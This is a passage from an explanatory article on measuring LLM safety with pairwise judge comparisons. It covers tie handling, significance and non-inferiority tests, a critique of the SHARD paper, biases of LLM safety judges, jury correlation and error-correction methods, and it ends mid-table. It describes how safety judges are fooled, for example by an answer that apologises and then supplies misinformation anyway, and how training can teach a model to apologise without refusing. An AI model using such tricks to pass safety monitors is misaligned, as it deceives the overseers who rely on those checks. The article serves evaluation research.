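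A sign test uses only the decisive comparisons. If the two models were equally likely to win each one, the 15 results would behave like coin tosses. Of the 32,768 possible sequences of 15 tosses, 576 have at least 12 heads and another 576 have at least 12 tails. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is therefore 1,152/32,768, or about 0.035. That is below the usual 0.05 cut-off, but if one win had been a loss, the split would have been 11 to 4 and the probability 0.12.

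The sign test gives no estimate of how large the difference is across all prompts. For that, evaluators can score each win as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. The average score is the net win rate. If w and l are the win and loss rates, written as fractions, and N is the number of prompts, then:

standard error = √((w + l − (w − l)²) / N)

In the example, the standard error is √((0.15 − 0.0081)/100), or about 3.8 percentage points. The net win rate is +9 points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, is about 2 to 16 points. This interval is approximate because there are only three losses, so the sign test is the safer guide to whether any difference exists.

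Suppose the evaluators add 100 easy prompts and the models tie on all of them. The sign test does not change. The net win rate falls from 9 points to 4.5 and its standard error from 3.8 to 1.9, so the estimate stays about 2.4 standard errors above zero. Extra ties shrink the average difference but barely affect the evidence about which model is ahead.

Switching between Rao–Kupper and Davidson does not change that evidence either. In both formulas, equal strengths make wins and losses equally likely, whatever the tie rate, so a test for equal strengths depends only on the 12-to-3 split between wins and losses.

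Counting each tie as half a win can lead software to overstate the standard error. Software built for Bradley–Terry may treat 54.5 wins and 45.5 losses as the result of 100 coin tosses. The half-tie win rate would then have a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95% interval from about 45% to 64%. Because that interval includes 50%, the difference could be mistaken for chance. The correct standard error is half that of the net win rate, or 1.9 points, which gives an interval from about 51% to 58%. The coin-toss calculation is too wide because it treats each tie as adding either zero or one point, when it always adds exactly half.

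An Elo gap based on 15 decisive comparisons is very imprecise. The exact 95% interval for the decisive win rate runs from 52% to 96%, which corresponds to a gap of anywhere from under 20 to over 500 Elo points. In a test this small, sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice between 129 and 241 Elo points.

### Counting prompts, not verdicts

All these calculations assume that the comparisons are independent. They usually are not if the evaluators collect several verdicts on each prompt, for example by using several judges or by repeating the comparison, as *STARS* does. Suppose a judge reads each of the 100 pairs in the example five times and always gives the same verdict. The count becomes 60 wins, 15 losses and 425 ties, and a sign test that treats these verdicts as independent puts the probability of such a split below one in a million. The evaluators have learned nothing new,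 because the models still differ on only 15 prompts.

In practice repeated verdicts agree often but not always. If m is the number of verdicts per prompt and ρ (rho) is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, a standard approximation is:

equivalent number of independent verdicts = mN / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 prompts, five verdicts on each, and a correlation of 0.8 between verdicts on the same prompt, the 500 verdicts give about as much information as 119 independent ones. Repeating verdicts on a prompt reduces the noise from an inconsistent judge, but only new prompts show how the models behave on other requests.

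The ribbon experiment had the same problem, but with people instead of prompts, because the same 30 secretaries compared all ten pairs of brands. Agresti explains that if the formula is right and the sample is large, ignoring such dependence still gives sound estimates of strength, but the standard errors are invalid. A paper can therefore report a reasonable win rate with an interval that is far too narrow.

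The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts on each prompt into one score between −1 and +1, then calculate the standard error from those scores. Another is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result from all the verdicts on the drawn prompts. If many prompts come from one template, such as the same question about twenty different poisons, it is better to average or resample by template, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too.

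### The missing information about safety

Fitting a formula to the three counts adds no information about safety. Davidson's strength ratio of 4 and ν of 14.2 would be the same whether the 85 ties were pairs of safe answers or of dangerous ones.

Adding more models does not solve this, because the strengths are relative. Glickman notes that Davidson's probabilities stay the same if both competitors' strengths, measured on a logarithmic scale, rise by the same amount.

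Research on chess offers a possible way around this. In 19,453 tournament games between players at most 200 rating points apart, Glickman found that stronger pairs drew more often, even after allowing for the rating difference. This is probably because strong players make fewer mistakes. Glickman therefore adds a term that lets the tie probability change with the pair's average strength.

The same term would not show whether tied answers are safe, because the average strength is still relative to the other competitors. A high average could mean only that the others are worse.

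Evaluators can record which kind of tie occurred before they fit a statistical model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of 128,287 human comparisons, codes an ordinary tie as 0.5 and a vote that both answers were bad as 0. A safety test could likewise have separate codes for "both safe" and "both unsafe". Analysts could still merge the two codes to fit a Davidson or Rao–Kupper model, but they couldn't recover the distinction if the judge had recorded only a tie.

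## What does a tie rate near 100% prove?

When nearly every comparison ends in a tie, evaluators usually conclude that the change they tested did not reduce safety. In the SHARD paper, Manoranjan and colleagues reported tie rates of up to 100%, but they doubted that ties alone were enough to support that conclusion and ran further tests.

### The SHARD result

SHARD aims to make models more helpful on sensitive requests without making them more dangerous. The model first rewrites each prompt and revises its answer, which requires no training. Its rewriting follows guidelines from moral philosophy, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that only preventing harm to others justifies restricting people. The researchers then train the model only on the revised answers that the judge found more helpful than the originals.

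The SHARD paper tests the method's inference-time stage on seven models. Helpfulness often changed a great deal. With Qwen3.5 27B, for example, the revised answer won on 70.1% of DoNotAnswer prompts and lost on 3.7%. Harmlessness barely changed, with the revised answers tying with the originals on 96.9% to 100% of DoNotAnswer prompts and 90.6% to 99.8% of LinguaSafe prompts, depending on the model. The paper concludes that SHARD "neither makes responses less safe nor introduces new harm".

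The method itself makes ties likely. The model is instructed to keep any refusal in the original answer and add helpful material, and to return the answer unchanged if it is already helpful and complete. When both answers contain the same refusal, the judge has no reason to rate either as more harmful unless the added material is dangerous.

### The comparisons that did not tie

An appendix to the paper gives the wins and losses behind these tie rates. The next table shows the inference-time results on the 3,267 LinguaSafe prompts, with intervals from the standard error formula in the previous section.

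| Model | SHARD wins | SHARD losses | Net win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| Phi-4 | 0.1% | 0.3% | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 1.8% | −1.1 | −1.6 to −0.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.6% | 2.1% | −1.5 | −2.1 to −0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 3.8% | −3.8 | −4.5 to −3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 8.9% | −8.4 | −9.4 to −7.4 |

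Chance poorly explains the imbalance for the last four models. With Llama 3.3 70B, SHARD lost about 124 comparisons and won at most one. On DoNotAnswer, it won no harmlessness comparisons with any model and lost 29 with Mistral 7B. The effect is small for most models but consistent in direction, although the paper takes the low rates as a sign that SHARD has no systematic effect on harm.

A tie rate doesn't show whether the remaining results were mostly wins or losses. The researchers also tested a simpler method, which just tells the model to assume that the user means well. With Llama 3.3 70B on LinguaSafe, the two methods tied with the original at similar rates, 97.2% of prompts for the simpler method and 96.1% for SHARD. But the simpler method won 1.8% and lost 1.0%, while SHARD won almost none and lost 3.8%.

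After training, tie rates on prompts held back from training ranged from 91.0% to 100% across the six models in the appendix, which leaves out Llama 3.3 70B. Mistral 24B had the lowest tie rate, but it won the other 9.0% of its comparisons, so by the judge's verdicts it improved the most.

### Are the tied answers safe?

Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that near-universal ties could hide unsafe content, and added three absolute checks. Llama-Guard-3 classified each SHARD answer as safe or unsafe without access to the original. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, gave an attack success rate, which is the share of requests a model complies with. XSTest supplied 200 prompts that a model should refuse.

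| Model | Ties after training | Safe by Llama-Guard | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.8–100%* | 100% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| Phi-4 | 97.1–99.0%* | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 95.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not given | not given | 24.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 91.0% | 91.5% | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% |

\* Two tables in the paper give different figures.

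Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have almost the same tie rate, but Mistral 7B complied with more than five times as many HarmBench requests. Models with similar tie rates can therefore differ greatly in safety. This does not show that the tied answers themselves were harmful, because HarmBench uses different prompts from the pairwise test, and a model could give safe answers in one and dangerous answers in the other.

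Llama-Guard gives more direct evidence because it scored answers to the paper's own prompts. It flagged 5.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as unsafe. In the trained-model comparison, Llama 3.1 8B won on 3.6% of prompts and lost on none. If Llama-Guard scored the same answers used in that comparison, at least 1.4% of prompts ended in a tie that involved a flagged answer, even if every winning answer was also flagged. The paper's conclusion that the ties "reflect genuinely safe outputs" fits the Qwen models much better than it fits Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 24B.

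The paper also gives no HarmBench results for any of the original models. It attributes the Mistral models' high rates to weaknesses they had before SHARD, which is plausible, but Mistral 7B's 38.8% could be an improvement, a decline or no change. The HarmBench results therefore don't show whether SHARD made the models worse.

The absolute checks include one before-and-after comparison. On LinguaSafe's most severe prompts, Llama-Guard rated 92.9% of Mistral 7B's original answers and 96.0% of its SHARD answers as safe. In the pairwise comparisons, however, Mistral 7B's SHARD answers lost more often than they won. The two evaluators may disagree, or SHARD may have changed some answers from unsafe to safe while making others slightly more harmful without changing their label.

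On XSTest, the five models tested refused 81.5% to 95.5% of the prompts. The paper reports that Llama-Guard rated 97.5% to 100% of the remaining answers safe, but this cannot be right, because Mistral 7B's figure is 97.5% and it failed to refuse only 20 prompts, which would make 19.5 answers safe. The percentages do fit all 200 answers, which would mean that Llama-Guard rated five of Mistral 7B's answers unsafe. If it rated all the refusals safe, those five are a quarter of the answers in which Mistral 7B did not refuse.

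### Checking a judge that nearly always calls a tie

Manoranjan and colleagues compared their judge with people on 50 random LinguaSafe pairs, each labelled by three crowdworkers. The judge matched the majority label on 81.6% of harmlessness comparisons, or 40 of 49, presumably because one pair had no majority. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 90%.

The agreement is weak evidence of the judge's skill. A program that printed "tie" every time would agree with people as often as people called ties. If the judge called a tie on all 49 pairs, which is quite possible given its tie rates on LinguaSafe, then the human majority saw a difference in nine pairs and called ties on about 82%, well below the judge's own rates. The paper does not report which answer people considered more harmful when they saw a difference. Some of those human verdicts may also be noise, since the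 crowdworkers agreed with one another less on harmlessness than on helpfulness by the paper's measure.

Two other language models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5, repeated the comparisons for four of the models and matched the original judge on 94.8% to 99.7% of harmlessness verdicts. This agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges who each call ties on 97% of pairs, and choose at random which pairs get a winner, will agree about 94% of the time. A better check would measure agreement only on pairs where at least one judge chose a winner.

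On helpfulness, the original judge called more ties than either extra judge. There is a hint that it was also more prone to calling ties on harmlessness. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.6-Luna gave a different verdict on 5.2% of pairs, but the original judge had picked a winner on at most 3.6%. So on at least 1.6% of all pairs, GPT-5.6-Luna must have picked a winner where the original judge called a tie.

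Medical trials that aim to show a new treatment is no worse than an old one have the same problem. Hiding which patient received which treatment normally stops an assessor from favouring one side. But Oczkowski (2014) points out in *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* that an assessor can still make a worse treatment look as good as the old one by reporting similar outcomes for everyone. Likewise, shuffling the order of two answers doesn't protect against a judge that calls everything a tie.

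### Ties at the ceiling

Ties can also be common because the test is too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's ceiling, and stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. Ties can't distinguish the two cases, so evaluators need an absolute score to know whether both models are near the ceiling. By Llama-Guard's count, the two Qwen models are near it, but Mistral 24B is not, because Llama-Guard flagged 8.5% of its answers.

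A tie rate near 100% is good news if the test covers the harms that matter and every model passes, because the models have then mastered the task. It is a problem if harder prompts would expose differences that the test no longer reveals.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, most of them not about safety. Older and smaller tests were more saturated, and keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference. The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculate uncertainty. To stop huge tests from dominating the results, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the top five models on a 400-question test score between 95% and 99%, treating the test as 20 questions gives a saturation index of 0.57, in the moderate band, while using all 400 gives almost zero. When the researchers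 switched to the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% remained in the same band.

Some differences survive near the ceiling. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied a method from educational testing to six safety benchmarks. Item response theory estimates a model's ability from which questions it passes as well as how many. Their version uses this formula:

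P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's safety ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. On a set of 1,000 prompts called Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

Part of that separation is well supported, but it is already visible in the raw scores. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 unsafe answers against one, a gap far too large to be chance. The formula mainly spreads out scores near the top of the scale. If all prompts had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, those two scores would be 3.8 units apart in ability. The models also rank in nearly the same order by ability as by raw score, with a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

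Small differences among the safest models are much less certain. If every prompt has a discrimination of 1, the paper's formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 units for a model expected to give one unsafe answer in 1,000, compared with about 0.15 for a model with 43 unsafe answers. The 95% interval for the safer model is almost three units wide, and a single mistake by the judge could shift its estimate noticeably.

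The units are also hard to interpret. The method starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under that assumption, about 12% of models would score above 1.19, but 87% did so or came very close. A gap of five units therefore doesn't mean that two models are five standard deviations apart among real models.

Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge several further limits. The formula treats safety as one trait, although a model may resist violent requests and still fail on self-harm. The difficulty and discrimination values depend on the models in the sample. The researchers also reduced every verdict to safe or unsafe, so a slightly careless answer counts the same as a catastrophic one. They checked the formula's predictions for each prompt on the same data they used to fit it.

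### "No difference found" and "no worse"

Even with a perfect judge and difficult prompts, a high tie rate does not prove that a model is no worse than its baseline. Suppose a model wins 2 comparisons, loses 4 and ties 94. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.69, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% interval for the net win rate runs from −6.8 to +2.8 points. With only 100 comparisons, the evaluators can't tell whether the model is somewhat safer than its baseline or considerably less safe.

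To show that a model is no worse, evaluators need a non-inferiority test. They choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they would accept, and check that the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for the difference stays within it. An equivalence test requires both ends to stay within the margin. An ordinary significance test cannot replace these tests, because a non-significant result may mean either that two treatments are alike or that the study was too imprecise to tell them apart (Axelsson, 2025, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*).

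Manoranjan and colleagues set no margin. With a margin of 2 points on the net win rate, their inference-time LinguaSafe results would divide the models as follows:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| No worse, within the margin | Both Qwen models, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Inconclusive | Mistral 24B |
| Worse by more than the margin | Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B |

Llama 3.3 70B fails this non-inferiority test with a tie rate of 96.1%. Llama 3.1 8B passes, although its whole interval is below zero, so the judge's verdicts show that SHARD made it slightly more harmful. Oczkowski notes that a treatment can be both worse and technically non-inferior. With a 5-point margin, only Mistral 7B would fail.

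Because the margin can decide the outcome, evaluators should fix it before they see results. In an example from outside safety, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) set a 5-point margin before the main runs for how much accuracy a model could lose when another model challenged its answers. The trained model passed, with an interval from −1.5 to +6.1 points, and the untrained one failed, with an interval from −28.8 to −13.5.

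Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to use less computing power, performs as well as the original. None stated in advance a numerical margin for equal performance. Singh also found 145 comparisons in which the two models had identical accuracy. In 128 of them, the models got different questions right, so gains and losses had cancelled out. A tie rate near 100% is better evidence in this respect than a net win rate near zero because, if the judge is reliable, it rules out large numbers of offsetting wins and losses.

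Frequent ties also reduce the number of prompts needed for a non-inferiority test. Singh uses a standard formula:

prompts needed = (2.49 × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of comparisons that are decisive and m is the margin, both written as fractions. The formula gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing if the models are equally safe. With a 2-point margin, evaluators need about 2,320 prompts if 15% of comparisons are decisive, but only about 460 if 3% are. In the 3% case, halving the margin to 1 point raises the number to about 1,860.

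The usual statistical approximations can fail when almost every comparison is a tie. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested whether a technique for speeding up text generation affects safety, using an equivalence margin of 3 points. The technique passed 25 of 27 equivalence tests. The other two, which measured general ability, failed because of the interval formula, even though the observed difference was zero. Even when no losses are observed, the true loss rate could be above zero, and the number of prompts determines how high it could be.

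### How large a loss is acceptable?

The choice of margin matters as much as the arithmetic. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises computer scientists to base the margin on a practical requirement instead of a round number. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points. That is a sensible reason for using 5 points to group models, but it does not show that 5 points of extra harm would be acceptable.

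Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration typically requires a new drug to preserve at least half of a cautious estimate of the existing treatment's benefit, according to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*. This rule could be far too lenient for AI safety. Safe RLHF training cut the harmful share of answers from about 53% to about 2%, so a later model could preserve half of that improvement and still give harmful answers more than a quarter of the time.

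The margin should also depend on how severe the harm is. Oczkowski notes that a margin of 2.5 points may be reasonable for itching, but the same margin for mortality would allow one extra death for every 40 patients. The harms in a pairwise safety test differ in severity at least as much. A 2-point margin might be acceptable for tactless phrasing, but on 1,000 prompts it would also allow a net loss of 20 comparisons over instructions for serious violence. The net win rate makes this worse, because 20 wins on tactless phrasing could offset those 20 losses. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a separate limit on losses for each type of harm.

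Small losses can also build up over time. Axelsson describes how treatment B can be non-inferior to A, and C to B, while C is worse than A by more than the margin. AI developers face the same risk if they compare each new version of a model only with the one before it. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would each be within a 2-point margin, but together they could make the model about 7.5 points worse. Developers can detect this drift by also comparing every version with the same early model, provided that model was acceptably safe.

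## How do judge errors distort the rates, and can they be corrected?

The intervals and margins in the previous sections account for chance in the choice of prompts, but they are calculated as if every verdict were correct. Judges make mistakes, and adding prompts doesn't remove them. How much these mistakes distort the rates depends on whether they favour one of the models.

Suppose there are no ties and the tested model gives the safer answer on 80% of prompts. If the judge picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, regardless of which model gave the safer one, the measured win rate will be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. Errors like these pull the rate towards 50%, which makes the difference between the models look smaller than it is.

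Now suppose the models are evenly matched, but the judge recognises 90% of the tested model's safer answers and only 70% of the baseline's. The tested model then wins 60% of comparisons (0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50%). Errors that favour one model can therefore make evenly matched models look different. These errors usually come from a feature of the text, such as tone or length, that is more common in one model's answers.

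### Five edits that should not matter

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how safety judges react to such features. They used 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, and 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about toxic language, misinformation, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse. They made five changes that don't affect an answer's safety and measured the effect of each in two ways.

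In the tie test, the judge compares an answer with an edited copy of itself. The correct verdict is always a tie, so the edited copy's net win rate should be zero. In the win-rate test, which is closer to a real evaluation, the judge compares answers from two different models. The researchers edit all of one model's answers and record how far its win rate moves. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges, in percentage points.

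| Edit | Tie test | Win-rate test |
|---|---|---|
| Apology: put a sentence of refusal before the answer | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Position: swap the order (plus means the first answer gains) | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Authority: add a fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Verbosity: say the same thing at greater length | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Halo: close with an offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

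The net rate of +97 belongs to GPT-4 Turbo. It means that at most 3% of the comparisons were ties, although the instructions told the judge to call a tie when both answers were equally safe. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The edited answer says that a chatbot cannot respond to this, then supplies the same tweets. Models usually apologise when they refuse, so a judge can do well on ordinary data by treating an apology as a sign of safety. That shortcut fails here because the edit adds an apology without making the answer safer.

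A judge could often agree with people and still favor the apology. Llama 3 70B matched the human verdicts more often than any other single judge, at 71%, but had a net preference of 66 points for the apology. Command R Plus was among the worst at matching people, at 62%, yet the apology had almost no effect on its verdicts. These agreement figures may understate the judges' skill, because the researchers encouraged annotators to choose the better-written answer when two were equally safe, but told the judges to declare a tie.

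Some verdicts also changed when the researchers ran the same judge again. For GPT-4 Turbo, 5.7% changed, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. These changes mostly cancelled out, and no judge's overall win rate moved by more than one point.

### Why near-equal answers are the most exposed

A feature such as an apology changes a judge's verdict only when its effect outweighs the real difference between two answers. Suppose an apology makes an answer look 2 points safer on a 10-point scale. It would decide the verdict between two answers that both deserve a 5, but not between a 9 and a 3. In the tie test, the two answers in every pair are equally safe, which is probably why the apology moved results by up to 97 percentage points there, but by no more than 15 when the judge compared different models.

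Position bias followed the opposite pattern. Most judges easily recognised two identical texts as a tie, but order affected their verdicts when the wording differed. Pairs that are equally safe but worded differently are therefore the most prone to position bias.

Before-and-after safety tests contain many such pairs. The earlier example had 12 wins, 3 losses and 85 ties. If new training makes the model apologise more on 10 of the tied prompts, and the judge wrongly prefers the more apologetic response each time, the count becomes 22 wins, 3 losses and 75 ties. The net win rate rises from +9 to +19 points with no change in safety.

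*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analyses a small dataset that shows the same pattern. When a judge compared a model with a near-copy on 14 prompts, it declared 12 ties and got the other two wrong. When it compared the model with a deliberately unhelpful one on 20 prompts, it declared two ties and got the other 18 right. Two wrong verdicts are weak evidence, and the reference labels came from GPT-5, not from people.

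Position bias is the easiest bias to remove, because evaluators control the order. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) judges every pair in both orders, which is the stricter method. Showing each pair once in random order also cancels the bias on average, but it can add a lot of noise. If the judge picks the second answer whenever it sees no difference, the 85 ties become random wins and losses, and the standard error of the net win rate rises from 3.8 points to about 10. Neither method removes bias related to apologies, because an answer contains the same apology in either position.

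*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This bias matters less when both answers come from the same model. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 wrote and judged every answer, so self-preference favoured neither side. The bias would be a greater concern if only one of the two models being compared had trained on text written by the judge.

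### Are newer judges more robust?

*Safer or Luckier?* tested judge models that are now old. Tests of newer judges give mixed results, perhaps partly because the tests differ in how close the paired answers are.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on general tasks. None had a verbosity bias above 0.010 on MT-Bench, a set of everyday requests, and the three Anthropic judges had an average position bias of only 0.020. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a verbosity bias of +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter answers (−0.12). The two papers measure the bias differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The larger values come from pairs in which one answer had added filler, and such pairs are probably much closer in quality than ordinary ones.

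The near-identical answers from earlier sections, which differed only in their citations or in where an advertisement appeared, also misled recent judges. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 usually preferred the answer with citations in Zhao and colleagues' equivalent pairs. The older judges mostly marked answers down for a fake source, so evaluators can't assume they know which answer a new judge will favor.

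*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested safety judges by adding nine fixed pieces of text to 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, and having eight judges grade each reply. Most judges' verdicts barely changed. Text that changed only the tone flipped up to 2.1% of the vulnerable judges' verdicts, and telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone cut its main weakness roughly tenfold. This is encouraging, but few of the replies were borderline, and the judges graded them one at a time, which may itself reduce such errors. None of these tests repeats the apology experiment on pairs of answers with current judges.

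*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges seldom changed their assessments when the context or the stated definition of safety departed from their own prior view. A judge may therefore apply its usual definition of "safer" even when the evaluator has written a careful one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harms such as violence. Their consistency also varied with the language and style of the text. A single error rate for a judge can hide this variation.

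### What a jury can fix

A vote among several judges can cancel biases that point in different directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries that decided by majority. The best jury combined Command R Plus, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R Plus resisted most of the edits, while the other two matched human judgments well and had opposite position biases of 18 and 16 points. This jury was much less sensitive to the edits than most single judges, but apologies and the position of the answers still affected its verdicts.

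The jury's majority vote did not remove the preference for apologies because two of the three jurors shared it. In the tie test, Llama's net preference of 66 points means that it chose the apologetic copy in at least 66% of comparisons, and Claude chose it in at least 46%. Both must have chosen it in at least 12% of comparisons, where the third juror could not outvote them. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology by 39 points or more, so almost any jury drawn from them would have the same problem.

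Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. The jury had nine models from seven families, and the main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. The earlier formula for repeated verdicts on one prompt also gives the number of independent votes a jury is worth, if ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it gives 2.18 votes, and adding judges at that correlation cannot raise the total above about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the jury was worth 1.99 votes.

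When all nine judges agreed on the main task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily hardly helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors overlap more. Choosing models from different companies also made little difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies. On RewardBench, the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and the jury 92.7%, though evaluators need labelled data to know which judge is best.

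The sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli did not test safety judgements, where judges' errors could overlap more because companies train their models on similar ideas of what a refusal looks like.

### Rankings can survive biased verdicts

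In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) provide the best evidence that these biases may not matter much. They used five tests with known answers, on subjects such as mathematics and science, and had a judge choose the better of two free-form answers without seeing the correct one. They then ranked the models by Bradley–Terry strengths estimated from these choices and compared the ranking with the models' true accuracy.

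In almost 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge still had to choose one, and could base its choice on little besides appearance. Yet on four of the five tests, its choices put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. Correcting for length, formatting and self-preference barely changed the rankings.

One reason is that an answer's appearance gave a clue to the model's accuracy. Some models failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves, a fault the paper calls echo. The researchers added echo to one answer in each of 500 pairs. On non-discriminative pairs, where both answers were correct or both were wrong, the judge's chance of choosing answer A fell from 65% to 29% when the echo was in A, and rose to 81% when it was in B. When exactly one answer was correct, the echo made no clear difference. Weaker models echoed more, so a judge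 that penalised echo tended to favour the more accurate model even on non-discriminative pairs.

The same could happen with safety. Among very different models, those that apologise more probably refuse more, so a judge's bias towards apologies would move the ranking in roughly the right direction. But Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to tasks with a known correct answer, and they did not test models trained to win comparisons. Training can easily teach a model to apologise without teaching it to refuse.

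Judge bias is also less likely to change a ranking of 10 to 27 models than the result of a before-and-after test. The researchers left out models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, although a check suggested that this had little effect on the results. A 5-point bias doesn't change the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard if they are 20 points apart. But in the SHARD tests described earlier, the net win rates ranged from 0 to −8.4 points, so a 5-point bias would have changed most of the conclusions. Remeli and Hardt note that biases may affect absolute numbers more than rankings.

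### Correcting a rate with human labels

Evaluators can also leave the verdicts as they are, measure the judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled, and adjust the final rate. The unsafe rate is the simplest case because each answer is either safe or unsafe. Two numbers describe the judge:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly safe answers that the judge passes as safe.

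The judge's flags include the unsafe answers it catches and the safe answers it flags by mistake. If θ is the true unsafe rate, then:

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

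θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a true unsafe rate of 10% produces a flagged rate of 10.8%. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.108 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.10. The formula also corrects win rates when there are no ties. In the opening example, the judge recognised 90% of one model's safer answers and 70% of the other's, and the formula corrects the false 60% win rate to 50%.

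The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction is erratic when the judge is poor.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids that division. It takes the judge's rate on all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 10.8% of all answers. In a labelled sample of 500, it flags 55 and people flag 50, so it overstates the rate by one point, and the corrected estimate is 9.8%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the rate in the human labels and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on all the answers and on the labelled sample. It uses the fraction that should give the most precise estimate, so a poor judge gets little weight.

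### How well do the corrections work?

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random 10% of the votes were used for calibration and the rest were treated as unlabelled. In some comparisons, the uncorrected interval around the judge's win rate never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, or more often, but their widths differed greatly.

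| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

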